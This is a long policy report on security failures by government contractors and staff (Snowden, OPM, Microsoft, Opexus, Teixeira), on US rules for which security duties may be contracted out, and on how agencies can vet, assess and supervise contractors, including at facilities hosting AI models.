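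The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June, through an alert that its security team had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it was also a victim.

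The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also misled the public, at least by delaying a correction. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of this and told the board so in November, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

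Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry and has since made more of its logs available at no extra charge. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### Digital escorts at the Pentagon

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft has a global workforce, so it used "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances. As ProPublica described it, an engineer abroad would explain a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government system. The escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful.

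Some of them worked for another company, Insight Global, which said it checked candidates' technical skills in interviews and trained them (Dudley, 2025, *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department*). One advertisement for the work offered pay from $18 an hour. Microsoft said an internal review process, Lockbox, checked whether requests were safe.

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts. But the security plan it gave the Pentagon did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy. The practice lasted about a decade under three presidents, and it is unclear how much Pentagon officials knew. ProPublica reported in one article that the system had escaped their notice, but in another that Microsoft had developed it to satisfy Defense Department officials who were worried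 about the company's foreign employees. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other parts of the government.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of ProPublica's first article. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review in July and announced an audit and an investigation in August. In September the Pentagon barred its technology suppliers from using staff based in China to work on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

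This is a proven failure of supervision, but nobody has shown publicly that an engineer in China misused the access. The lack of reported incidents is only slightly reassuring, because escorts who cannot recognise a harmful command would not know to report it.

### The deleted databases at Opexus

Opexus sells software that federal agencies use to handle investigations and Freedom of Information Act requests. It hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in 2023 and 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included conspiring to hack into the State Department while they were working as government contractors. Opexus admitted that its background checks had missed this, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*.

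In early 2025 a background check by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the bank regulator, found the brothers' convictions, which Opexus had missed. Opexus fired them on a call on 18 February, while at least one of them could still log in. According to the Bloomberg account cited in Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025), Muneeb Akhter started deleting databases during the call.

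In December 2025, the Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that one of two brothers deleted about 96 databases. It also alleges that the brothers blocked other people from changing the databases before the deletions and destroyed evidence afterward. Prosecutors say the same brother copied IRS data and, a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

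Opexus was FedRAMP-certified when the Senate HELP Committee published *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on OPEXUS Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*, which notes that certified companies must have policies for screening staff. Opexus had such a policy, but it did not work.

Opexus has since extended its standard background check to ten years, according to SC Media. A ten-year check would have found the brothers' 2015 convictions when they were hired, but it would miss them today. Cutting off their access before the call would have been a simpler safeguard because it does not depend on knowing who is dangerous.

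### Failures by government personnel

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents on Discord, a chat service. Teixeira looked after computer systems at an air base and had a Top Secret clearance. He could read intelligence on JWICS, one of the two networks from which Snowden had copied files.

The Air Force's inspector general found that people in Teixeira's unit had seen warning signs and failed to report them fully. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. The next month his superiors ordered him to stop looking into material unrelated to his job, and in early 2023 someone saw him reading such material again. He kept his access throughout. On night shifts, a crew of about three people could be alone with the systems for hours. The Air Force disciplined 15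 people, and in November 2024 a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

No contractor stood between the Air Force and Teixeira. His commanders could have cut off his access the same day, but they did not.

The dispute over Social Security data is harder to classify, because the people involved had official permission to see it. In 2025 staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, sought access to the Social Security Administration's records. A federal judge restricted their access in March, but the Supreme Court allowed it in June while the case continued.

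That August the administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The administration replied that the data was in a secure environment cut off from the internet and that it knew of no breach. In January 2026, however, government lawyers corrected earlier statements to the court and said that DOGE staff had shared data through the servers of Cloudflare, an outside company the administration had not approved for this purpose. The administration could not establish exactly what they had shared.

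Borges's allegation remains disputed, but the government itself admitted in the court filing that government staff moved data to a private company's servers without their agency's knowledge. The CISA chief who put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT was also a government official.

### What keeps going wrong

The organisation most at fault was rarely the first to find the problem.

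| Case | How long the problem lasted | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Almost 11 months after the bulk copying began | Newspapers, on the day Booz Allen reported him missing |
| Littlejohn | About two years | Newspapers |
| OPM, second intruder | 11 months | A contractor on OPM's security team |
| Microsoft email | About a month | The State Department |
| Digital escorts | About ten years | Journalists |
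| Opexus hiring | One to two years | A bank regulator's background check |
| Teixeira | More than a year | Internet users and journalists |

The email theft ended soonest, and in that case the State Department had its own log, its own alert and people able to interpret them. One case cannot prove that these ended the theft sooner, but if the department had relied on Microsoft to notice, the hackers might have gone on reading its email for much longer.

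Most of the losses were larger because people had more access than they needed. Snowden and Teixeira maintained computers, and neither needed to read most of the intelligence they took. This is hard to fix because administrators must be able to repair systems and copy files. An employer can limit how much one administrator can do alone, but an account gives the same access whether a soldier or a contractor uses it.

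Access also tends to remain in place after the reason for it has ended. Snowden could still use his old desk after changing jobs, Teixeira could still read intelligence after his superiors had told him to stop, and the Akhters could still log in while Opexus was firing them. Similarly, Microsoft's key still worked more than two years after it was due to be retired. Removing access costs less than most security measures, but someone has to be responsible for doing it, and a contractor's personnel office may not control the accounts on an agency's network.

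Better vetting would have helped in some cases. Opexus could have found the twins' convictions in public court records, and a call to the CIA might have raised doubts about Snowden. Better vetting might not have stopped Littlejohn, who had no known record of such behaviour. Government vetting is not always cautious either. Teixeira received his clearance even though his school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons.

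The evidence on hidden subcontracting is thinner, because it comes mainly from Microsoft's digital escorts. Snowden's work for Dell also involved a chain of firms, but the NSA knew about it, and an NSA manager rebuked him directly for a rude email. The escort arrangement was worse because nobody in the chain both understood the commands and answered to the Pentagon. The escorts had clearances but lacked the engineers' skill, and the security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon did not mention that any of the engineers were foreign.

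### Why counting cases cannot show which employer is safer

Anyone could make a list of famous leaks and count how many came from contractors. The count would not show whether contractors are more dangerous, because it leaves out how many contractors had access and never leaked anything. The useful figure is a rate:

Risk = incidents ÷ (people with access × years of access)

If contractors caused half the incidents but made up two thirds of the people with access, they would be the safer group.

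Of seven people whom US prosecutors have charged since 2013 with taking or leaking highly classified material, three were contractors: Snowden, Harold Martin, who hoarded NSA files at home, and Reality Winner, who sent a report on Russian hacking to journalists. The other four worked for the government: Teixeira, the NSA developer Nghia Pho, and Joshua Schulte and Asif Rahman of the CIA.

In October 2012 about 1.4 million people held Top Secret clearances, and about 483,000 of them, or 34%, were contractors. Contractors account for a larger share of the seven cases, three of them or 43%, but seven is a small sample. If everyone with a clearance were equally likely to offend, at least three of seven offenders would be contractors about 44% of the time.

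| True risk of a contractor compared with other clearance holders | Contractors expected among seven cases | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 1.4 | 16% |
| The same | 2.4 | 44% |
| Twice as high | 3.6 | 79% |

The list is consistent with all three possibilities. It is also incomplete, and one name could easily change the result. Adding a contractor would raise the contractors' share to 50%, and removing one would lower it to 33%.

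A longer list would still need to account for differences in access. A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but some holders rarely open a classified file while others administer whole networks. Agencies hire many contractors to run computers, so contractors may have more opportunity to steal data than the average official with the same clearance. A fair comparison would match contractors who administer networks with officials who do the same. Comparisons between firms would also need to account for size. Snowden, Martin and Littlejohn all worked for Booz Allen, but the company had about 25,000 employees in 2013, most of them with clearances. A firm of that size would have more scandals than a small one even if it chose its people equally well.

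Publicity also distorts the count. The GAO reported that between 2012 and 2021 the IRS completed about 1,700 investigations of employees suspected of deliberately looking at tax records without permission, and confirmed a violation in about a quarter of them. Few of these cases made the news, whereas Littlejohn's did because of whose records he took and what he did with them. Agencies may also prefer to discipline their own staff quietly, while a dispute with a contractor is more likely to end up in court or before Congress.

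Counting victims instead of cases does not help compare contractors with agencies. OPM lost data on 21.5 million people because it kept that many people's files within reach of one account, regardless of who employed the account's owner. For a breach like Microsoft's, the number of staff is the wrong denominator. A better one would be the number of mailboxes or systems that each supplier or agency ran, and for how long. Even then, a large cloud provider may attract more skilled attackers than a small agency's server room.

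An agency could get a better answer from its own records by comparing contractors and employees who do the same job on the same system, and counting every confirmed misuse of access, including minor ones. If one in 1,000 employees and two in 1,000 contractors misused access each year, the agency would need about 23,500 person-years of records from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 5,000 people in each group, that would take nearly five years.

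## Which security duties may a government hand to a contractor?

American law reserves certain decisions for federal employees and lets agencies hire firms for most other work, usually including guarding. Congress has also passed separate laws for particular places, so a private company may supply armed guards for a nuclear weapons plant but generally not for an army base. These rules do not depend on whether contractors or officials leak more secrets.

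### Decisions reserved for officials

US policy calls work "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The definition, from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, covers work that involves discretion in using federal authority or value judgements in making decisions for the government. Examples include signing a contract that binds the United States and making a decision that significantly affects a private person's life, liberty or property. The definition normally excludes gathering information, giving advice, and routine internal services such as building security, mail operations and cafeterias.

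That suits someone who checks badges in an office lobby better than it suits an armed guard, who may have to decide within a second whether to shoot somebody.

In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued a policy letter to help agencies apply the definition. Under the letter, work is inherently governmental if it uses the sovereign powers of the state, such as the power to arrest, or if a contractor's choice would commit the government to one course of action when others were open. A contractor may still make choices if agency rules keep them within an acceptable range and officials can review and override them.

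The official who reviews a contractor's work must be able to judge it. OFPP warned against "rubber stamp" approval, in which an agency relies so heavily on the contractor's knowledge that it cannot judge the work. Microsoft's digital escorts at the Pentagon had a similar weakness, since they could refuse to enter a command but often could not tell whether they should.

Some commenters on the draft letter wanted another test, which would have reserved work for officials wherever contracting it out created serious risks because the government could not control the contractor well enough. This is close to the economists' argument about incomplete contracts. OFPP rejected the test because it expected it to confuse agencies and to reserve much the same work. Guarding may be an exception, since the law treats it as routine although buyers find its quality hard to judge.

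### Work that needs closer supervision

OFPP also described work that contractors may do only under closer supervision. Some of this work is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions, meaning a contractor could easily start making the government's decisions. OFPP's examples include several jobs found at a secure AI facility, such as inspecting the work, handling sensitive information and building rooms that resist eavesdropping. An agency must first give special consideration to using its own staff for such work. If it hires a contractor, it must limit what the contractor may decide, assign enough qualified employees to supervise, and deal with conflicts of interest.

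A "critical" function is one an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. OFPP declined to publish a list because critical functions differ between agencies. Contractors may do critical work, but the agency needs enough employees who understand it and could continue it, alone or with another firm, if the contractor failed. Network security would probably be critical at an agency that uses an AI system for its main work every day.

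OFPP clarified in 2012 that the letter applies to the Pentagon as well as civilian agencies, but nobody can sue to enforce it. Even a court ruling that the Constitution makes a function inherently governmental would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*. In practice, enforcement depends mainly on the agencies themselves and the budget office.

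### The rewritten procurement rules

As of March 2026, section *7.503 Policy* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, prohibited contracts for inherently governmental functions and gave 20 examples. It also gave 19 examples of work that is generally open to contractors but may come close to being inherently governmental. Before an agency invites bids, one of its officials must state in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental work.

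The Trump administration is rewriting the whole regulation but has so far changed little in this part. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025) compares the old text with the interim version of September 2025 and shows that the ban, both lists and the written statement survived with small changes. In June 2026 the council that writes the regulation proposed moving the subject to the part on service contracts, which it called "a logical home", according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the proposals would also remove the rules on "A-76" competitions, in which federal employees and private firms compete for the same work.

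In 2011 OFPP added combat, and security work that is likely to turn into combat, to its list of reserved work. Neither the March 2026 regulation nor the interim text lists them, so the rewrite has left an older gap in place. Both lists are only examples, so the omission does not give agencies permission to contract out this work, but a purchasing officer who reads only the regulation could miss the restriction.

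This could matter to a US agency that wants to hire guards for an AI facility in the Gulf. Under OFPP's letter, the responsible official has to judge whether there is "significant potential" for the guards' work to become combat, and should consult the military commander when American troops are present. The risk of a drone strike alone might not rule out contractors, because guards would take shelter from drones rather than fight them. A plan for the guards to hold off armed attackers on the ground would be much harder to justify. Contractors may always defend themselves and other people against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

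### The ban on contract guards at military bases

A law known as 10 U.S.C. 2465 bars the Pentagon from spending its funds on contracts for firefighters or security guards at any military installation or facility. The Pentagon's purchasing rule, *237.102-70 Prohibition on contracting for firefighting or security-guard functions*, repeats the ban and its exceptions. For guards, there are three:

- The base is outside the United States, and using troops as guards would make their units less ready to fight.
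- The government owns the installation but a private company operates it.
- A contractor was already doing the work on 24 September 1983.

A fourth exception covers only firefighters, who may replace deployed troops for up to a year. Congress can also relax the ban temporarily, as it did for the Army after 2001.

The ban depends on where the guards work and who pays them, so it applies to a base whether or not the base holds AI chips. But if the Pentagon owned an AI facility and hired a company to run the whole installation, the second exception would let it pay for contract guards there. It generally could not do so if military staff ran the facility.

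The position is less clear for a commercial data centre on leased military land, such as those planned at Fort Bliss and Dugway. A company that pays its own guards is not spending Pentagon money. But if the Army bought computing from the company at a price that included security, one could argue that the Army was paying for guards on its own base.

The Air Force's supplementary rule, *5337.102-70 Prohibition on Contracting for Firefighting or Security-Guard Functions*, applies the ban to guard work for which the installation's commander is responsible. This definition would help the company, because it clearly covers the gate of the base but probably not a door inside the company's own building. The Army and the courts do not have to follow the Air Force's reading, so the lease should state who is responsible for each door.

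### Why nuclear weapons sites are different

The Energy Department can let contractors carry guns and make arrests. Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets the energy secretary authorise federal employees, contractors and subcontractors to carry firearms on duty, as the Department of Energy (2015) explained when it changed its arrest rules. According to FindLaw's *§ 10.1047.2 Scope*, those rules cover guards who protect nuclear weapons, nuclear material, nuclear facilities, classified matter and related property.

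FindLaw also lists the offences for which guards may arrest people, including trespassing on a site and disclosing secret nuclear data. The department lets only its own federal guards use these rules to arrest someone for assaulting a federal officer.

The same rules could cover an AI facility. If the Energy Department stored classified files in one of its own data centres, the words "classified matter" would seem to let it use armed contractors there. A commercial data centre that did no classified work would have a much weaker case for using them, even on land leased from the department. Congress has made other such exceptions. Syfert's *Permission to carry firearms* reproduces a law that lets NASA arm contract guards who protect federal property.

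No single principle clearly explains these rules. Contractors guard the uranium at Y-12, and few things are more dangerous, so Congress cannot have reserved the most dangerous sites for public guards. Congress has also let contractors exercise sovereign power. A statute allows them to arrest people at nuclear sites, although OFPP gives arrest as an example of inherently governmental work.

Who runs the site may best explain why the rules for nuclear weapons plants and military bases differ. Companies have run American nuclear weapons plants since the Second World War, and the ban on contract guards at bases has an exception for installations that companies operate. A base commander can give soldiers orders in an emergency, whereas a contractor's guards take orders from their employer. The commander can also lawfully use troops instead of hiring guards, because the Posse Comitatus Act does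 not prevent troops from protecting military property.

But this does not explain why contract guards protect federal office buildings, which agencies run themselves. The remaining differences are probably historical. The 1983 exception, for example, protects old contracts whether or not they were a good idea. Congress wrote none of these laws with AI in mind, and two identical data halls holding the same model could have different kinds of guards because different departments owned them.

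Germany's constitution requires that public servants, as a rule, carry out permanent tasks that involve sovereign authority. Yet the German armed forces have long hired private companies to guard many of their barracks. A statute allows the defence ministry to give these guards powers to check and detain people and to use force, provided they are reliable, fit and properly trained. The German approach makes guards' powers depend on their training and character, which seem more relevant to protecting an AI facility than whether a company operates the base. That does not prove that German guards do a better job than American ones.

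### Responsibility for information systems

The rules for computer security are more consistent. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including those that a contractor runs for it. The protection must match the harm a breach could do. An agency head can delegate the work to officials and hire a company to do much of it, but remains responsible for the result.

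This responsibility is mainly to the president and Congress. Katherine Archuleta resigned as OPM's director in July 2015, even though one of the intruders had used a contractor employee's account. The act does not excuse a contractor, which may still owe damages or lose its contract.

On 12 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a memorandum known as NSPM-12. It gives a committee of defence, intelligence and budget officials the power to set security rules for national security systems. NIST's standards are now the minimum for these systems unless the committee decides otherwise, which brings their rules closer to those for ordinary federal systems.

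NSPM-12 also lets the director of the NSA issue emergency directives, a power that dates from a presidential memorandum of January 2022. The director can issue one when there is a substantial threat to these systems, or when intelligence indicates that an adversary can attack them and intends to. A directive instructs an agency's head to take "any lawful action" regarding the operation of a system, including one that another organisation runs on the agency's behalf. This could mean installing a fix, cutting a connection or turning the system off.

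The National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) describes these directives as binding. That is a reasonable reading for agencies, since the director acts under the president's authority. The article also claims that a directive can "flow directly to a contractor" without the contractor's consent. The memorandum gives less support for this, because under it directives go to the head of the agency, who then has to get the contractor to act.

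How easily an agency can make a supplier follow emergency directives depends on the contract. The government's standard terms for commercial services, which many cloud contracts use, have long required both sides to agree to any change. If the contract does not oblige the supplier to follow such directives, the agency may have to negotiate during an attack. It can disconnect its own users or end the contract, but neither step repairs the supplier's servers. An agency should therefore put the obligation in the contract before it moves any data.

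Agency heads remain ultimately responsible for managing risk in their own systems, even though the NSA can issue directives, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*.

### Five tasks at a government AI facility

Suppose a civilian agency owns a data centre in the United States where an AI model answers officials' questions about classified files. The system handles classified information, so NSPM-12 applies to it. The agency could probably divide five security tasks like this:

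| Task | What a contractor may do | What officials should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the gate | Check badges, search bags and respond to alarms | Police powers, unless a statute gives them to contractors |
| Vetting staff | Collect records and interview people who know the applicant | The decision to grant or refuse a clearance |
| Monitoring the network | Watch traffic, investigate alerts and block known attacks | Control of criminal investigations and counter-intelligence operations |
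| Deciding who may see data | Open and close accounts under the agency's rules | The rules themselves, and cases that need judgement |
| Ordering a shutdown | Turn the system off in circumstances the agency has defined | The decision in all other circumstances |

Guarding the gate is the easiest task to contract out, although the law does not clearly separate ordinary building security from armed defence against a raid. An agency that wants contractors to fight off attackers would be safer asking Congress for a statute like the Energy Department's.

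Under the procurement regulation, only officials may conduct hearings on a person's eligibility for a security clearance. The regulation does not list the initial clearance decision, but that decision also commits the government to a choice and should stay with an official. A contractor can still influence it through the file it compiles. An official who reads a thin file, like the one USIS compiled on Edward Snowden, may approve someone whom a fuller file would have ruled out. Similarly, if a contractor monitors employees and decides which warning signs to pass on, officials cannot act on the ones it leaves out. OFPP's letter forbids contractors to pre-empt officials' decisions in this way, but it sets no numerical limit on the warnings a contractor may filter out.

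Monitoring a network can give a contractor access to sensitive information, which puts its work on the "closely associated" list. The list excludes work under the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for contractors that handle classified material. An agency may therefore have to supervise a contractor more closely because it can see personnel records, but access to military secrets does not by itself require this. The program has its own security rules, but they do not ensure that the agency's staff understand what the contractor's analysts are doing.

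The contractor should also stop acting on its own when it finds a suspected spy. If it alone decided to let a foreign intelligence service stay in the network to learn more about it, as OPM did with an intruder in 2014, it would arguably be directing a counter-intelligence operation, which the regulation reserves for officials.

The rules on public requests for government documents are a useful model for access to data. A contractor may help prepare an agency's reply, but an official has to approve it unless the request is routine and needs no judgement. An AI system makes this division of work harder to maintain. When an official asks the model a question, software filters select which files to search and which passages to show. If the supplier wrote those filters, it may in effect be deciding who sees what, many times a day. Neither the policy letter nor the regulation's lists cover this.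 The agency could reduce the problem by approving the filters' rules itself and testing whether they hide the files they should.

Shutdowns are difficult because there may be little time to get an official's approval. An intruder with a fast connection could copy a large model in under half an hour, possibly before a contractor's analyst can reach a senior official at night. OFPP's letter advises agencies to consider whether time pressure would make their control over a contractor ineffective, in which case government employees may have to do the work. The agency could keep an official with the authority to order a shutdown on duty at all hours. It could also decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown, for instance by telling the contractor to cut the connection whenever more than a set amount of data leaves the model's servers. The contractor would then be carrying out the agency's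 decision. But stopping the system could interrupt an intelligence mission, and only an official should decide how much interruption is worth risking to protect the model.

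## How can a government check and enforce a contractor's security?

A government controls a contractor's security mainly through the contract. Officials set security requirements, vet the company and its staff, ask for proof that the requirements are met, monitor the work and punish false statements. An agency generally has no right to inspect a private data centre unless the contract grants it, so it needs to settle these terms before signing.

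### Section 1513

For AI that the Pentagon buys, Congress ordered a new set of security requirements in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) tells the Defense Secretary to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for these systems. It covers more than the finished model. Source code, weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software all count as part of the system. The framework must deal with:

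- insiders and other risks to and from the department's workforce
- staff training
- counterfeit parts and poisoned data from suppliers
- deliberate tampering
- theft and accidental exposure
- monitoring, management and incident reporting, including an evaluation of commercial monitoring products

None of these items mentions guards or fences, although the general instruction covers physical security. The item on insiders mentions only the Pentagon's workforce, not the contractor's. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon can fill both gaps, but Congress gave it little guidance on how.

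The requirements must become stricter as the risk rises. The strictest apply to the most capable AI systems, which skilled hackers would most want to steal or alter. Contractors must give these systems protection "similar to" that of national security systems. The word "similar" leaves the Pentagon some freedom, so a commercial data centre might not have to follow every rule written under NSPM-12.

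The framework does not bind companies by itself. The Secretary must amend the defence purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that companies developing, deploying, storing or hosting the Pentagon's AI have to follow it. Each company's duties should match its tasks, so one that only hosts a model would have different duties from the model's developer. The Secretary must also weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favour speed, because Defense Secretary Hegseth declared in a January strategy memo that "speed wins".

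The section's only fixed deadline was 16 June 2026, for a progress report to Congress. It sets no date for the framework or the contract rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). There was no public sign of the framework by early December, so contractors had no new rules to follow. A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its own use of AI and required a report on weaknesses by 31 August.

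The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence act, for fiscal year 2027, on 8 December, but Congress still had to pass it. Section 1513 remains in force unless the new act amends it.

### Vetting the company and its staff

Before awarding a contract, an official must decide that the bidder is "responsible", which means it has the money, the skills and an honest record. A company that will handle classified information also needs a facility clearance. A Pentagon agency checks who owns and controls the company, and it also clears the senior managers. Employees who will see classified information need their own clearances. For unclassified work, an agency may let the company do the first check on its staff, as happened with Opexus.

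Officials now also have to ask where a bidder's AI comes from. The 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though it allows case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban also covers companies that High Flyer funds or supports. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* therefore advises contractors to investigate who made and who owns the AI they use. The Pentagon will depend heavily on what contractors report.

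### CMMC and its suspension

Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts have required companies that hold controlled unclassified information to follow NIST's SP 800-171. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on companies' own assurances that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to change that.

| CMMC level | Requirements | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
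|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic measures | The company, every year | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The company, every three years | In force |
| 2, certified | The same 110 | A private assessor that the company hires and pays, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | The 110 and 24 more | Pentagon assessors | Suspended |

The first phase, based mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase, which would have made certification by private assessors a general requirement, was due to start a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gave two reasons: the cost was driving small companies away, and there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. Officials must now remove the suspended requirements from invitations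 to bid, and from existing contracts when they next extend or amend them, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still protect the information, and the Pentagon checks this through self-assessments and some reviews by its own staff.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. The original rule estimated that an assessment would cost each of about 76,000 businesses between $104,670 and $117,768, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). The higher figure may include the cost of the security measures, which contracts already required.

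Suspending the assessments should save a company only the cost of being assessed. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security firm's summary of an investigation by Federal News Network, describes 997 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, though some objected to assessors' fees. A company whose main expense is software will save little from the suspension unless it neglects its security.

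The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents suppliers, backed the pause. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argued that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. Both have money at stake, but the MORSECORP case, described below, supports the Cyber AB's position.

The Senate committee's bill for 2027 would instead have helped with the fees through grants of up to $100,000 per company, according to the National Law Review. Pillsbury mentions a proposed grant programme of $50 million, which would pay for 500 grants of that size, or fewer than one for every 150 businesses.

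The Pentagon has not decided what to do next. Its technology chief, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In late October the Pentagon's task force set out options, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes and a narrower restart of the second phase. None had official approval at that point. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework as an extension of schemes such as CMMC, so the Pentagon may add requirements for its most valuable AI to a system that has lost most of its independent checks.

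### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the programme for commercial cloud services, has kept its outside assessors. In the traditional process, a provider finds an agency to sponsor it, describes its security in a very long document and hires an accredited assessor to test it. A service of moderate sensitivity must meet 323 controls. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the assessment. Afterwards, the provider scans for weaknesses every month, and an assessor retests some of the controls every year.

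Assessors cannot examine every machine in a large data centre, so they take samples. Suppose 5% of the servers have a dangerous setting and an assessor checks 20 at random:

Chance of missing the problem: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The assessor would have to check 59 servers to bring that chance below 5%. An intruder may need only one of the bad ones.

FedRAMP began testing a faster process, called 20x, in March 2025. Providers do not need a sponsor, and they replace much of the written description with automated evidence that their systems are properly set up. The programme started with low-risk services, gave priority to AI products that August, and extended the trial to moderate-risk services in a second phase that ran into 2026. Automated checks can cover every server and run every day, which should solve much of the sampling problem. They are good at finding a missing update, but they cannot show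 whether an administrator would question a strange request from a colleague. Providers may also concentrate on what the software measures.

### Assessors who depend on their customers

Under both FedRAMP and CMMC's certified level, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor known for failing companies may lose business, which creates an incentive to be lenient. Accreditation and rules that bar assessors from certifying companies they have advised reduce this problem, but the company still pays the assessor.

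ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP's reviewers lacked confidence in their ability to judge GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government work, because the company had not documented it properly. According to a former reviewer, two firms hired by Microsoft to assess the service told FedRAMP privately that they could not get complete information from the company. On this account, the assessors noticed the problem but had little power to make Microsoft, their customer, solve it. FedRAMP authorised the service in December 2024. Agencies were already using it by then, so the government would have found it hard to refuse.

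The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution inspections. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories later polluted less.

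The method is not specific to pollution, though its effect might be smaller at a data centre because security is harder to measure than smoke. The Pentagon or FedRAMP could collect a fee from each company, assign its assessor and have government staff repeat a few of the assessments. This would not fix the shortage of assessors, which was one of the Pentagon's two complaints about CMMC.

### Subcontractors

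The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause requires a contractor to pass the same duties to any subcontractor that will handle protected information, and that subcontractor must do the same with its own subcontractors. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) notes that the second phase of certification would also have applied to subcontractors.

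The Pentagon has a contract only with the company at the top. If a supplier three levels down ignores the rules, officials usually have to work through each company in between, and the top company may not know that the supplier exists.

Security can also fail because nobody tells the contractor that the information needs protecting. Contractors told the Pentagon that officials mark controlled information inconsistently, according to SC Media. A small firm that receives an unmarked drawing may reasonably assume that the clause does not apply.

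Outside IT companies are another weak point, because they may have administrators' passwords without receiving any defence documents. An early version of CMMC would have required many of them to hold their own certificates. Summit 7's *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope* (2026), a podcast from a company that sells CMMC services, criticises the decision to drop that requirement, because every customer now has to show separately that the same provider is secure. With certification suspended, a customer that assesses itself generally also judges its IT company.

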